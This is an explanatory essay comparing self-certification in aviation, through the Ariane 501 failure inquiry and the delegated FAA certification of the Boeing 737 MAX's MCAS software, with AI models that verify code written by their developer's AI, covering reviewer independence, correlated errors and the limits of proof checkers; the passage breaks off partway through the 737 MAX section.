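# When developers certify their own work: Ariane 501, the Boeing 737 MAX and AI that verifies its developer's code

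## What certification, delegation and independent review mean

Certification is a formal finding, by or for a public authority, that a product meets the rules. In several industries, the company that makes the product also does much of the checking behind that finding. AI developers have begun to do something similar with software, using the same models to write programs and then to test them, review them or prove them correct. If a company's AI writes a program and the company's AI also reports that it is correct, how far can others trust that report?

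Ariane 501, the first flight of a new European rocket, failed in 1996 because of reused software and an assumption that its reviewers did not notice. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a certification that missed a danger in the flight-control software. Boeing's own staff had made some of the official findings in that certification. Both cases involve people checking the work of other people, so applying them to AI requires a few clearly defined terms.

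### Specification, verification, validation, certification

A specification is a statement of what a system must do and under what conditions. Suppose a company makes a hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein. The nurse types in a dose in milligrams, and the software converts it to a volume of liquid. The specification might require the software to divide the dose by the drug's concentration, deliver that many millilitres, and refuse any dose above 50 milligrams.

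Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. A tester enters 20 milligrams at a concentration of 2 milligrams per millilitre and checks that the result is 10 millilitres, then enters 51 milligrams and checks that the system refuses it.

Validation is checking that the specification itself is right for the real world. Suppose a hospital uses the pump on a children's ward, and the specified dose of 50 milligrams is safe for an adult but deadly for a small child. The pump will deliver 50 milligrams as specified and pass every verification test. Only someone who thinks of the children's ward will find the problem. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies study of the software for NASA's Space Shuttle, observed that practitioners no longer try to separate verification from validation and treat them together as "V&V". The distinction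 is worth keeping for AI, because a system can pass verification and still fail validation, as the pump does.

Certification comes last, when an authority makes a legal decision that the pump meets the rules for medical devices. The authority may base that decision largely on the maker's own evidence. If the rules don't cover children, the authority can properly certify a pump that is dangerous on that ward.

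### Why authorities delegate

Under American aviation law, the manufacturer must show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it does. Delegation means that the FAA lets somebody else make that finding on its behalf.

The most obvious reason the FAA delegates certification work is that it has too few staff to do it all. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation set up a panel of aviation experts, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) put the agency's aircraft certification staff at about 1,340, compared with about 7,500 private designees, people whom the FAA authorizes to do part of its work. From 2013 to 2017, the staff was responsible for 4,173 approvals of modifications to existing designs and 10,340 approvals of new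 parts, along with much other work.

The other reason for delegating is expertise. The committee reported that certification experts at the FAA and in industry shared a belief that engineers lose touch with new technology while they work for the regulator, and that a system relying entirely on FAA staff would fall behind. Canada and the European Union also delegate. The practice exists outside aviation too. The think tank Brookings, in *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, cited a US rule that assigns parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

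The system as a whole has a good safety record. According to the Special Committee, deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. The committee credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of delegation, if it had any.

### How the ODA works

Federal agencies were using private individuals to examine and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, as Elias (2021) recounts in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress. The present programme for companies, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and lets a company's own staff make certification findings for the FAA. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a company with an ODA typically performs functions that it would otherwise ask the agency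 to perform. For example, an aircraft manufacturer may approve changes to its own products.

U.S. law (49 U.S.C. 44702(d), *Issuance of certificates*) allows the head of the FAA to delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The head of the FAA may withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason, and may reopen and reverse a delegate's decision.

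The company selects and pays the reviewers, who are known at Boeing as authorized representatives and in the law as unit members. Under section 44741 of the U.S. Code, each must be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or an employee of one of its suppliers. Selections made since January 2022 also need FAA approval, and the agency has 30 days to approve or refuse each one.

Lawmakers and the FAA have tried to protect people in this position. The next section of the code makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the agency. The FAA's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), require the company to keep conflicting duties away from its unit members. Elias quotes the FAA's position that designees are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations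 that employ them". That describes their legal status, but the manufacturer still pays their salaries. Unit members also far outnumber the FAA employees who oversee Boeing. Boeing had 1,399 unit members when the Special Committee reported, and a year later Elias put the FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners at about 40 employees.

Only the FAA, not its designees, may approve departures from policy, new or unproven technologies, exemptions, and special conditions for novel design features. In December 2020 Congress added a limit for any airliner feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate findings about such a feature until the agency itself has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA may also inspect a company's facilities and records at any time, and may suspend or end the company's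 authorization.

A type certificate approves an aircraft design, while an airworthiness certificate approves an individual aircraft as built to that design and safe to fly. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that Boeing would regain authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 jets. The FAA had taken that authority away in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Someone who checks an aircraft against its design will pass an accurate copy of a flawed design.

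### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have standard terms for how independent a reviewer is from a developer. The IEEE (2005), a professional body that publishes engineering standards, defined three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 on verification and validation. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. The National Academies used the same three kinds, and the Space Shuttle program is an example of how each can weaken.

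Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also have their own tools or test the shared ones, since a faulty tool can hide the same error from both developers and reviewers. At IBM, one of the Shuttle's software contractors, the developers and the internal checking team reported to different parts of the company. The National Academies still considered such internal teams prone to errors of omission, because the two groups shared an organization, an environment and a corporate culture.

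Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organization, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and report without needing the developers' permission. Intermetrics, an outside contractor on the Shuttle, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It examined other parts only after the Shuttle programme had identified them as pressing. Reviewers who let the programme choose what they examine lose some of this independence, whatever the terms of their contract.

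Financial independence puts the reviewers' budget beyond the developers' control. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but the Shuttle programme office partly funded its review work.

The IEEE graded five common arrangements on the three scales:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a wholly separate organization | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
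| Modified: separate reviewers who report to the main contractor | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated: outside reviewers who work side by side with the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
| Internal: other staff of the same developer | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded: developer's staff who work alongside the team and check that it follows procedure | minimal | minimal | minimal |

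Software whose failure could kill people generally calls for the classical form of independent review. But the US Air Force told the National Academies that findings arrive later the farther reviewers are from the developers, and internal reviewers start with knowledge of the system that outsiders have to acquire.

Developer-run AI verification, in which a company uses its own AI to check code that the AI wrote, belongs near the bottom of this table. The IEEE wanted outside reviewers for their fresh viewpoint, and a new session of the same model has the same training as the session that wrote the code. This is a problem even though the new session has no memory of writing the code and so could be counted as a reviewer who took no part.

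### Three ways a review can fail

The table grades arrangements. Sorting failures by how the error got past the reviewer is also useful, and three routes cover most cases.

The reviewer may depend on the developer. An engineer checking her company's pump thinks of the children's ward that will use it, but she also knows that her manager has promised delivery this month. Defenders of delegation answer that a manufacturer has good reason to listen to its engineers, because air crashes come soon after the mistake and investigators trace them to whoever was responsible, which makes skimping on safety bad for business. Brookings reported this argument but judged that fear of these consequences did not appear to have held Boeing back on the 737 MAX. The argument is weaker still for ordinary software, where a fault may surface years later in somebody else's product and no public body investigates.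 An AI reviewer has no salary to lose, but it still depends on the developer, which trains it, writes its instructions and decides which of its reports anyone else will read.

A reviewer may see only what the developer shows. An outside laboratory reviewing a medical pump, for example, might receive the results for adult doses but not be told that the sales staff have approached a children's hospital. According to the Special Committee, no regulation in January 2020 required a manufacturer to tell the FAA its design assumptions, although critical ones usually came up when the agency reviewed how the manufacturer proposed to show compliance. The manufacturer's early description of its design also helped determine which parts the FAA would examine directly, so an omission at that stage could keep the agency from examining the part with the problem.

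The reviewer may also share the developer's assumptions. Even if the laboratory has its own budget and every document it asks for, it will pass the pump in good faith if its engineers have only ever worked on adult wards. A correlated error is a mistake that author and reviewer tend to make together, so that the review misses it. Protecting reviewers from pressure does not help here, because they have not noticed a problem that anyone might want to suppress. An IEEE standard warned that internal reviewers can overlook errors by "using the same assumptions" that hid them from the developers. The same standard expected two independent sources to produce similar errors only rarely. Two runs of one AI model are hardly two independent sources, and how often they err together should be measured.

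### What a proof checker does, and what AI can take over

A proof checker, which has no close counterpart in the aviation story, is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. For the pump, someone would write the specification as a mathematical statement: for every dose up to 50 milligrams and every concentration above zero, the program delivers the dose divided by the concentration, and for every larger dose it refuses. A proof of that statement covers every input, while a tester can try only some.

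The checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. An AI that is biased toward passing the pump, or that misunderstands it, cannot get a bad proof past the checker. This is an advantage over a human reviewer, who can be pressured by a manager, and it makes AI verification better than its precedents in one respect. However, the checker does not test whether the definitions and the statement are right. If the statement uses 50 milligrams where the children's ward needs a different figure, the proof will still go through without making the ward safer. The checker also cannot detect differences between the mathematical model of the pump and the actual motor.

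How much the advantage is worth therefore depends on what else the AI has done. A developer can have its AI write the code, the specification, the tests or the proof, or review the result. If people write the specification and the AI writes the code and the proof, the checker verifies the AI's work against the specification, and people have one short document to get right. If the AI instead writes the code and the tests, and has misread "dose" as the dose per hour, the tests may well contain the same mistake and the code will pass them. If one AI does all five tasks, the checker can still confirm that the code and specification agree, but both are based on the AI's reading of what the hospital wanted, and no one else has stated what that was.

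### What different kinds of evidence can establish

An accident report can show in detail how one error passed particular reviewers, because investigators can reconstruct events and compare them with the documents. It can't show how often reviews fail, because it doesn't cover the reviews that caught errors. A survey can show how many reviewers report pressure, though the result depends on who answers and how frankly, and a reviewer who felt pressure may still have made the right finding. An experiment can identify a cause by changing one thing, such as whether a model reviews its own code or another's. Its result applies only to the tasks and models tested, and models change within months. Observation of current practice shows what companies do, but not what a different arrangement would have caught. The FAA's decision of July 2026 rested on this kind of observation. From September 2025,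 Boeing and the agency had taken weekly turns at the final checks on new aircraft, and the agency concluded, as Funk reported, that both were issuing similar findings. That is good evidence that Boeing's staff applied the checks much as the government's inspectors did, but it doesn't show whether both missed faults that neither was looking for.

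## The Ariane 501 inquiry: reused software and an assumption reviewers did not see

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana with four research satellites on board. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) said at the time that it had delegated management of the programme to the French space agency, CNES. The two agencies appointed an independent Inquiry Board of nine members, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions of the French Academy of Sciences, to find the cause. The board's findings were published within seven weeks in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

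ESA's *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation* (1996), a statement issued soon after the explosion, described the agency's reviews and ground tests as "extremely tough checks" on every choice. Those checks all missed the fault that later destroyed the rocket. The fault was in software that the programme had reused from Ariane 4, the previous model.

### From the break-up back to one number

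The Board traced events backwards from the wreckage. Its times count from H0, the start of main engine ignition, about seven seconds before lift-off.

At H0 + 39 seconds, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The resulting load tore the boosters from the main stage, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended.

The rocket had turned so sharply because the main on-board computer had commanded the nozzles of both boosters and the main engine to swing as far as they could go. The computer steered using data from an inertial reference system (SRI), which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. At that moment, part of the data was a diagnostic pattern reporting a fault. The computer treated the pattern as flight data and made a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred.

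The SRI had sent the pattern because its software had encountered an exception, an error that interrupts a program. The backup SRI had stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.

The exception arose when the software converted a number from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, and the programmers had not protected this conversion, although they had protected similar ones in the same part of the code.

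The number was the "horizontal bias", which indicates how precisely the SRI is aligned. Alignment happens before launch, when the unit calculates which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so once the rocket moves, the software treats its motion as sensor error and the results are meaningless. On Ariane 5, the calculation still ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off. The horizontal bias depends on horizontal velocity, which builds up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.

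Search teams recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. Simulations with the flight data then reproduced the whole sequence of events. Later disputes have therefore been about why nobody found the fault in time and what would have exposed it.

### Why the calculation was running, and why it had no guard

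On Ariane 4, the alignment software kept running after lift-off, until 50 seconds after the SRI entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this gave the ground equipment time to regain control, and the crew could restart the countdown without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the programme kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

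Engineers did not guard every variable because the project had set a target that the SRI's computer should use no more than 80% of its capacity, and checks take computing time. They analysed every operation that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because further reasoning indicated that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

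The Board found that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. In *Ariane 5*, Bashar Nuseibeh (1997), a software engineering researcher at Imperial College, judged the decision correct when the engineers made it and wrong once the requirements changed. The Board was more critical, finding that nobody at the time had analysed or fully understood what values the variable might take if the alignment software ran after lift-off. The engineers were right about Ariane 4, but they and their successors lacked the analysis needed to see under what conditions that conclusion would stop being true.

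Board member Colin O'Halloran later gave a slightly different account in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), where he recalled that the programmers had written a guard and then removed it to reduce the processor's load. The Board's published findings describe a decision to leave the variable unprotected but don't mention that a guard was removed.

The Board saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. In its view, it was "even more important" that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. That decision made the error much harder to find, because the people responsible for the unit had a specification that did not describe the flight it would make.

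### Why two identical units gave no protection

The two SRIs had the same hardware and software. One was active while the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

An identical backup unit is a good defence against parts that break at random. If each unit has one chance in a thousand of breaking during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. A backup gives much less protection against a design error, because both units run the same program on almost the same measurements. A number too large for one is too large for the other, so the backup is almost certain to fail as well, and ten units would have stopped just as the two did. Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that a system of identical copies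 fails whenever a design fault is triggered, however many copies there are. In the same way, a second reviewer is less useful when both reviewers tend to make the same errors.

The error led to the loss of the rocket because of the specification for handling exceptions. After any exception, the SRI had to report the failure, store the details in memory and shut down its processor. It could not usefully restart in flight, because the rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. The Board attributed this drastic rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Switching off a broken unit and relying on the backup makes sense for such failures. On flight 501, however, two healthy units shut down under the rule because of a calculation that the rocket no longer needed. The Board suggested that they could have kept sending their best estimates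 of attitude instead.

The supplier had built what the customer asked for. A check of the SRI against its specification would have shown that the processor stopped after an exception, as required.

### How simulators replaced the real units

Engineers rigorously tested the SRI's resistance to the flight environment, in conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was likely to produce. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Engineers could have done so on the ground by feeding simulated acceleration signals into the unit while a turntable rotated it. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. The main reason it gave for the omission was that the specification did not include the trajectory, so the test engineers had no requirement to test against.

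The Functional Simulation Facility, at the site of the Industrial Architect, the company responsible for the rocket as a whole, provided another opportunity. Engineers there simulated many complete flights on planned and degraded trajectories, with much of the real equipment connected. But they used purpose-built software modules in place of the SRIs.

The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. The project dropped that plan in 1992 for four reasons:

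- The SRIs should count as fully qualified after their own equipment tests.
- The facility's artificial signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate breakdowns only with a model, since real equipment would not fail on request.
- The SRI worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the facility in cycles of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

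The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. A system test should show whether the whole rocket works for its particular mission, and the Board thought giving up some accuracy was clearly better than leaving the SRI out. It also saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such a critical unit.

The supplier had tested the real SRI, but not with the Ariane 5 trajectory. When the Industrial Architect simulated that trajectory, it used a simulator in place of the real SRI. A simulator can reproduce only the behaviour its makers know about, and nobody knew about the overflow. After the accident, investigators ran the real SRI software with the real trajectory, and the units failed as they had in flight.

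### What the reviewers could and could not see

Reviews of the software took place at every level and involved all the major partners as well as external experts. The Board credited them with handling "literally thousands" of problems and acknowledged that design errors of this type are hard to detect. One of the diagnoses Nuseibeh collected from specialists was that nobody from outside the project had helped review the specifications, code and supporting documents. The Board's account contradicts this as a general statement, but the Board also recommended including outsiders in reviews of exactly those materials, which suggests that their involvement at that level had been limited.

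External reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption. The source code did not refer directly to a justification for leaving three variables unprotected, and the project had a very large amount of other documentation. The Board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The programme's way of managing equipment made this worse. In *Ariane-5*, de Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane department explained that the programme had treated each piece of hardware and any software inside it as a single item. Reviewers did not study that software in the same detail, and it appeared only in the hardware's functional specifications. People responsible for the rest of the rocket knew too little about the embedded software's detailed design or its effect on other software.

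Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect and had agreed to omit the trajectory. Adding more reviewers from these partners would not have brought a fresh view of decisions the partners had already accepted.

The review therefore failed because reviewers did not see the relevant information and shared the developers' assumptions. The Board described no reviewer who kept quiet under pressure from an employer, and there was no regulator for the industry to capture. People trusted the reused SRI because of its good record, even though the conditions behind that record had changed. Assumptions carried over from an earlier design also matter in the case of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, though that case involves a regulator.

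### A proof that holds only for the old rocket

Whether a mathematical proof would have caught the error depends on what the proof assumes. The small example below illustrates this with invented figures, because the Board did not publish the values of the horizontal bias.

Suppose that on Ariane 4 the horizontal bias, *b*, never exceeds 8,000 while the alignment software is running. The largest value that a 16-bit signed integer can hold is 32,767, about four times as much, which looks like a comfortable margin. An engineer writes this statement for a proof checker:

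*For every b, if b is between 0 and 8,000, then converting b to a 16-bit integer does not cause an overflow.*

The conversion overflows only if the result falls outside the range from −32,768 to 32,767. By assumption, *b* lies between 0 and 8,000, which is inside that range, so there is no overflow. The checker accepts the proof, and the engineer can leave out the guard and save computing time.

The programme now moves the software to Ariane 5. If the horizontal bias rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, it can reach five times its old value, or 40,000, and the conversion fails. The proof is still valid because the statement it proves covers only values up to 8,000. Even on the morning of the launch, the proof would pass the checker again, because the code, the statement and the proof are all unchanged.

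One way to make the problem visible is to remove the assumption and try to prove that the conversion never overflows for any value of *b*. That statement is false, so no proof exists, and the engineer has to add a guard, such as one that replaces any value above 32,767 with 32,767.

The other option is to keep the assumption and require a further proof, for each rocket that uses the software, that *b* stays below 8,000 throughout the flight. For Ariane 4, the trajectory data would supply that proof. For Ariane 5, the proof would fail with the right trajectory, but the partners had left that trajectory out of the specification. A careful engineer might have noticed the omission, but a less careful one could have copied the old limit of 8,000 into the new specification, and the checker would have accepted it.

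Le Lann reached the same conclusion about the real rocket. He wrote that flight 501 would have failed as it did even if engineers had proved every module correct against "the specifications at hand". This limit applies whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

### Would a written contract have exposed the fault?

The best-known proposal for preventing a repetition came from two software researchers, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer. Their article *Design by Contract* (1997) identifies the underlying fault as the reuse of a module without a precise specification attached. In the method the article is named after, programmers write a "contract" for each module as part of its code. A precondition states what must be true before another part of the program may use the module, and a postcondition states what the module will then deliver. For the SRI, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition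 that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum.

They thought this would probably have prevented the crash. During testing, the computer could have checked the contract automatically. More importantly, a competent quality team would have compared every use of the module with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated it. The article also promoted Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for contracts, and argued that reusing software without "Eiffel-like assertions" invited disaster.

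Ken Garlington, an engineer who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, was unconvinced. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) first objected that the proposed precondition applied to a number that was already an integer. The SRI failed while converting a floating-point number into an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. The Board's account supports this. He also pointed out that the precondition set no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow as well. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but two specialists made them while writing about a known fault. A programmer on the project would have had to write the contract without knowing where the fault was.

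Garlington doubted that the Ariane team would have written this precondition at all, since they considered an overflow improbable. On this point, the Board's findings better support Jézéquel and Meyer. The engineers had identified the horizontal bias as one of seven variables at risk and had reasoned about its limits. They therefore knew of the constraint, and a rule requiring them to write it down might well have worked.

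His point about the reviewers is harder to answer. A reviewer needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to see that Ariane 5 would break the contract, but the SRI developers' specification did not include it. A reviewer from the main contractor might have had access to it, but the main contractor had taken part in the decision to leave it out, and Garlington thought the reviewer might even have been the same senior engineer. Contract checks during testing would not have helped either, because a check can catch only values that occur in the test, and no test ran the real SRI through an Ariane 5 trajectory.

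Leaving the checks switched on in flight could have been useless or even harmful. A violated contract normally raises an exception, and the SRI's specification required the processor to stop after any exception. Unless someone had also changed that rule, the violation would have shut down both units just as the overflow did. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves expected that limits on computing time would have ruled out such checks in flight.

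Garlington preferred an integrated test with the real SRI. The Board's findings support him, since its simulations after the flight reproduced the failure with the code unchanged. But they also support Jézéquel and Meyer's central idea. The Board criticized the SRI's specification for not stating the operational restrictions that followed from how the programmers built the software. It wrote that such a declaration "would have served to identify any non-compliance with the trajectory of Ariane 5". This is close to a contract, though it could be in plain English and in a separate document.

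The claims for a particular programming language are much weaker. The SRI's software was written in Ada. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, complained that supporters of a favourite language tend to say after every disaster that it would have prevented the problem. He observed that almost any extra care in the right place would have been enough in this case. Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new context. This leaves little disagreement between him and Garlington.

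### Software error or system engineering error?

Le Lann thought the whole discussion focused on the wrong people. The Board had attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", but he argued that the programmers had correctly implemented the specification they received. System engineers decide how to divide a rocket into units and what each unit must do, and in his view it was their job to tell the programmers how large the horizontal bias could become. If the supplier had built the conversion as an electronic circuit with the same 16-bit limit, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and calling that a hardware error would have explained little.

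*The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, a later note by Le Lann, reduced the explanation to a single root cause. Engineers who knew Ariane 5 knew that it did not need alignment after lift-off, but nobody turned that knowledge into a requirement. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, half Ariane 4 and half Ariane 5, for which the software would have been suitable. On the two Ariane 5 flights after the failure, the alignment function was inhibited after lift-off.

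Many of the Board's findings support this view. The supplier followed its specification, the partners had omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory from it, and the software kept an Ariane 4 requirement that Ariane 5 did not need. Even the agencies' own summary, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software" for the failure to detect the fault. The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure* calls Le Lann's argument compelling and says a causal diagram of the accident supports it.

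Le Lann's claim of a single root cause is less persuasive. Switching off alignment would have saved flight 501, but the next software error common to both SRIs would still have shut them down together. His earlier report had listed several separate faults, including the reliance on identical units. He was also somewhat unfair to the Board, whose recommendations on trajectory data, complete system tests and the division of authority among the partners all concerned system engineering.

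Like Jézéquel and Meyer, Le Lann was advocating a method, in his case one where engineers prove that the design of the whole system meets its requirements before anyone builds the parts. Under it, the customer would have had to state the range of horizontal velocity for Ariane 5. This would have worked if the method had stopped the partners from agreeing, as they did, to leave the trajectory out. But a proof about the whole system can rest on an old assumption, just as a proof about one conversion can.

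Nuseibeh preferred to call this a failure of risk management, because nobody revisited a risky decision when the project changed. Whatever the label, the critics largely agree that the fault would have come to light if someone had compared the SRI's limit with the Ariane 5 trajectory, or had tested the SRI on that trajectory. A contract makes the limit easier to find, a system specification supplies the trajectory, and an integrated test can reveal a conflict that nobody thought to look for. The integrated test has the strongest support, because investigators later ran a very similar test and saw the failure.

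### The Board's recommendations

Several of the Board's 14 recommendations deal directly with hidden assumptions. The Board wanted reviewers to receive an explicit statement of all restrictions on the use of each piece of equipment containing software. Engineers were to identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment would supply, and check these assumptions against the restrictions. They were also to verify the range of each variable, include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and give the justification documents the same attention as the code.

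The Board also recommended that reviews of specifications, code and justifications include people from outside the project and "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". The SRI had passed its equipment tests, so a reviewer who checked only for a pass would have found no problem. It would have been more useful to ask whether those tests resembled an Ariane 5 flight.

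ESA, CNES and the companies involved accepted all the recommendations, according to ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996). The agencies estimated the cost of the failure, up to the end of the rocket's qualification, at 288 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). They gave the Industrial Architect, the main contractor, the added role of "software architect", responsible for checking the software in every piece of equipment, and brought outside experts into the software reviews. As de Dalmau and Gigou reported, engineers changed the SRI so that it no longer ran alignment in flight or shut down its processor after an exception. The new checking arrangements made sense for a fault that had fallen between the companies' responsibilities, but they did not create a separate body with its own budget and authority.

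The Board's broadest recommendation was to presume software faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. It believed that the programme had done the opposite, considering software correct until someone showed it to be at fault. It therefore wanted critical equipment to have a backup plan that allows for software errors as well as broken parts, and every mission-critical device to have declared operating limits. Under these rules, the SRI's successful flights on Ariane 4 would have counted as evidence only about Ariane 4, and the partners would have had to demonstrate the unit again under the conditions of Ariane 5.

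## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations: how a delegated certification missed MCAS

The reviewers of the Ariane software did not see the assumption that destroyed the rocket. On the 737 MAX, some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about parts of the danger but did not tell the agency. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The official inquiries largely agree on what happened during the certification but disagree about whether delegation was to blame.

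### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Believing it had no time to design a new aircraft, it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground and the new engines would not fit in the old position, so engineers mounted them farther forward and higher. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift.

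The change also showed up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre. The resistance should build smoothly as the pilot pulls back on the control column, but on the MAX it slackened. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem well enough, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

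The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when nothing else was wrong. The House committee linked this design to Boeing's assumption that pilots could deal with any malfunction. If pilots reliably correct a fault within seconds, the fault does little harm and a second sensor seems unnecessary. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Christopher Hart, chair of this international panel of aviation authorities, wrote that certification should favour designs that remove or reduce a hazard over designs that depend mainly on the pilots' response.

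Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. In March 2016, the company gave the software more authority to move the stabilizer at low speed, to meet FAA requirements for the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. FAA engineer Mike Dostert wrote in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a white paper critical of his own agency, that this authority increased fourfold. Hart said MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

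MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. If the pilots did not undo the first activation, two full activations of the new version would move the stabilizer eight times as far as one activation of the original. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as three separate safety issues. Each made the others worse, since a false reading from one sensor would have mattered less if MCAS had moved the stabilizer only slightly, or only once.

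### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

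The aircraft left Jakarta the next day as flight 610, with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it as many alarms went off. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had no known technical problems when it left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had already done so.

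In both accidents one bad sensor was enough to start the sequence, and the certification should have dealt with that possibility. Some people blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance. There were maintenance failings, and photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair on the Lion Air aircraft showed a different aircraft. The flight to Jakarta also showed that a crew could recover if somebody identified the cause, but that crew had a third pilot with no other duties, and airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

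### How most of the work passed to Boeing

The FAA has amended the 737's 1967 type certificate for each new model, including the MAX, so its review of the MAX concentrated on the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process reported that the FAA and Boeing divided the work into 93 certification plans. The FAA initially judged that it could delegate 35 to Boeing's own reviewers and retained 58. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (the Joint Review) put Boeing's initial share at about 40%, which fits these figures.

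Boeing's share then grew. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification, including the flight control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Fierce Sensors' press account of a government audit. If that percentage refers to plans, it amounts to about 81 of the 93. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency handed the final approval to Boeing late in the process.

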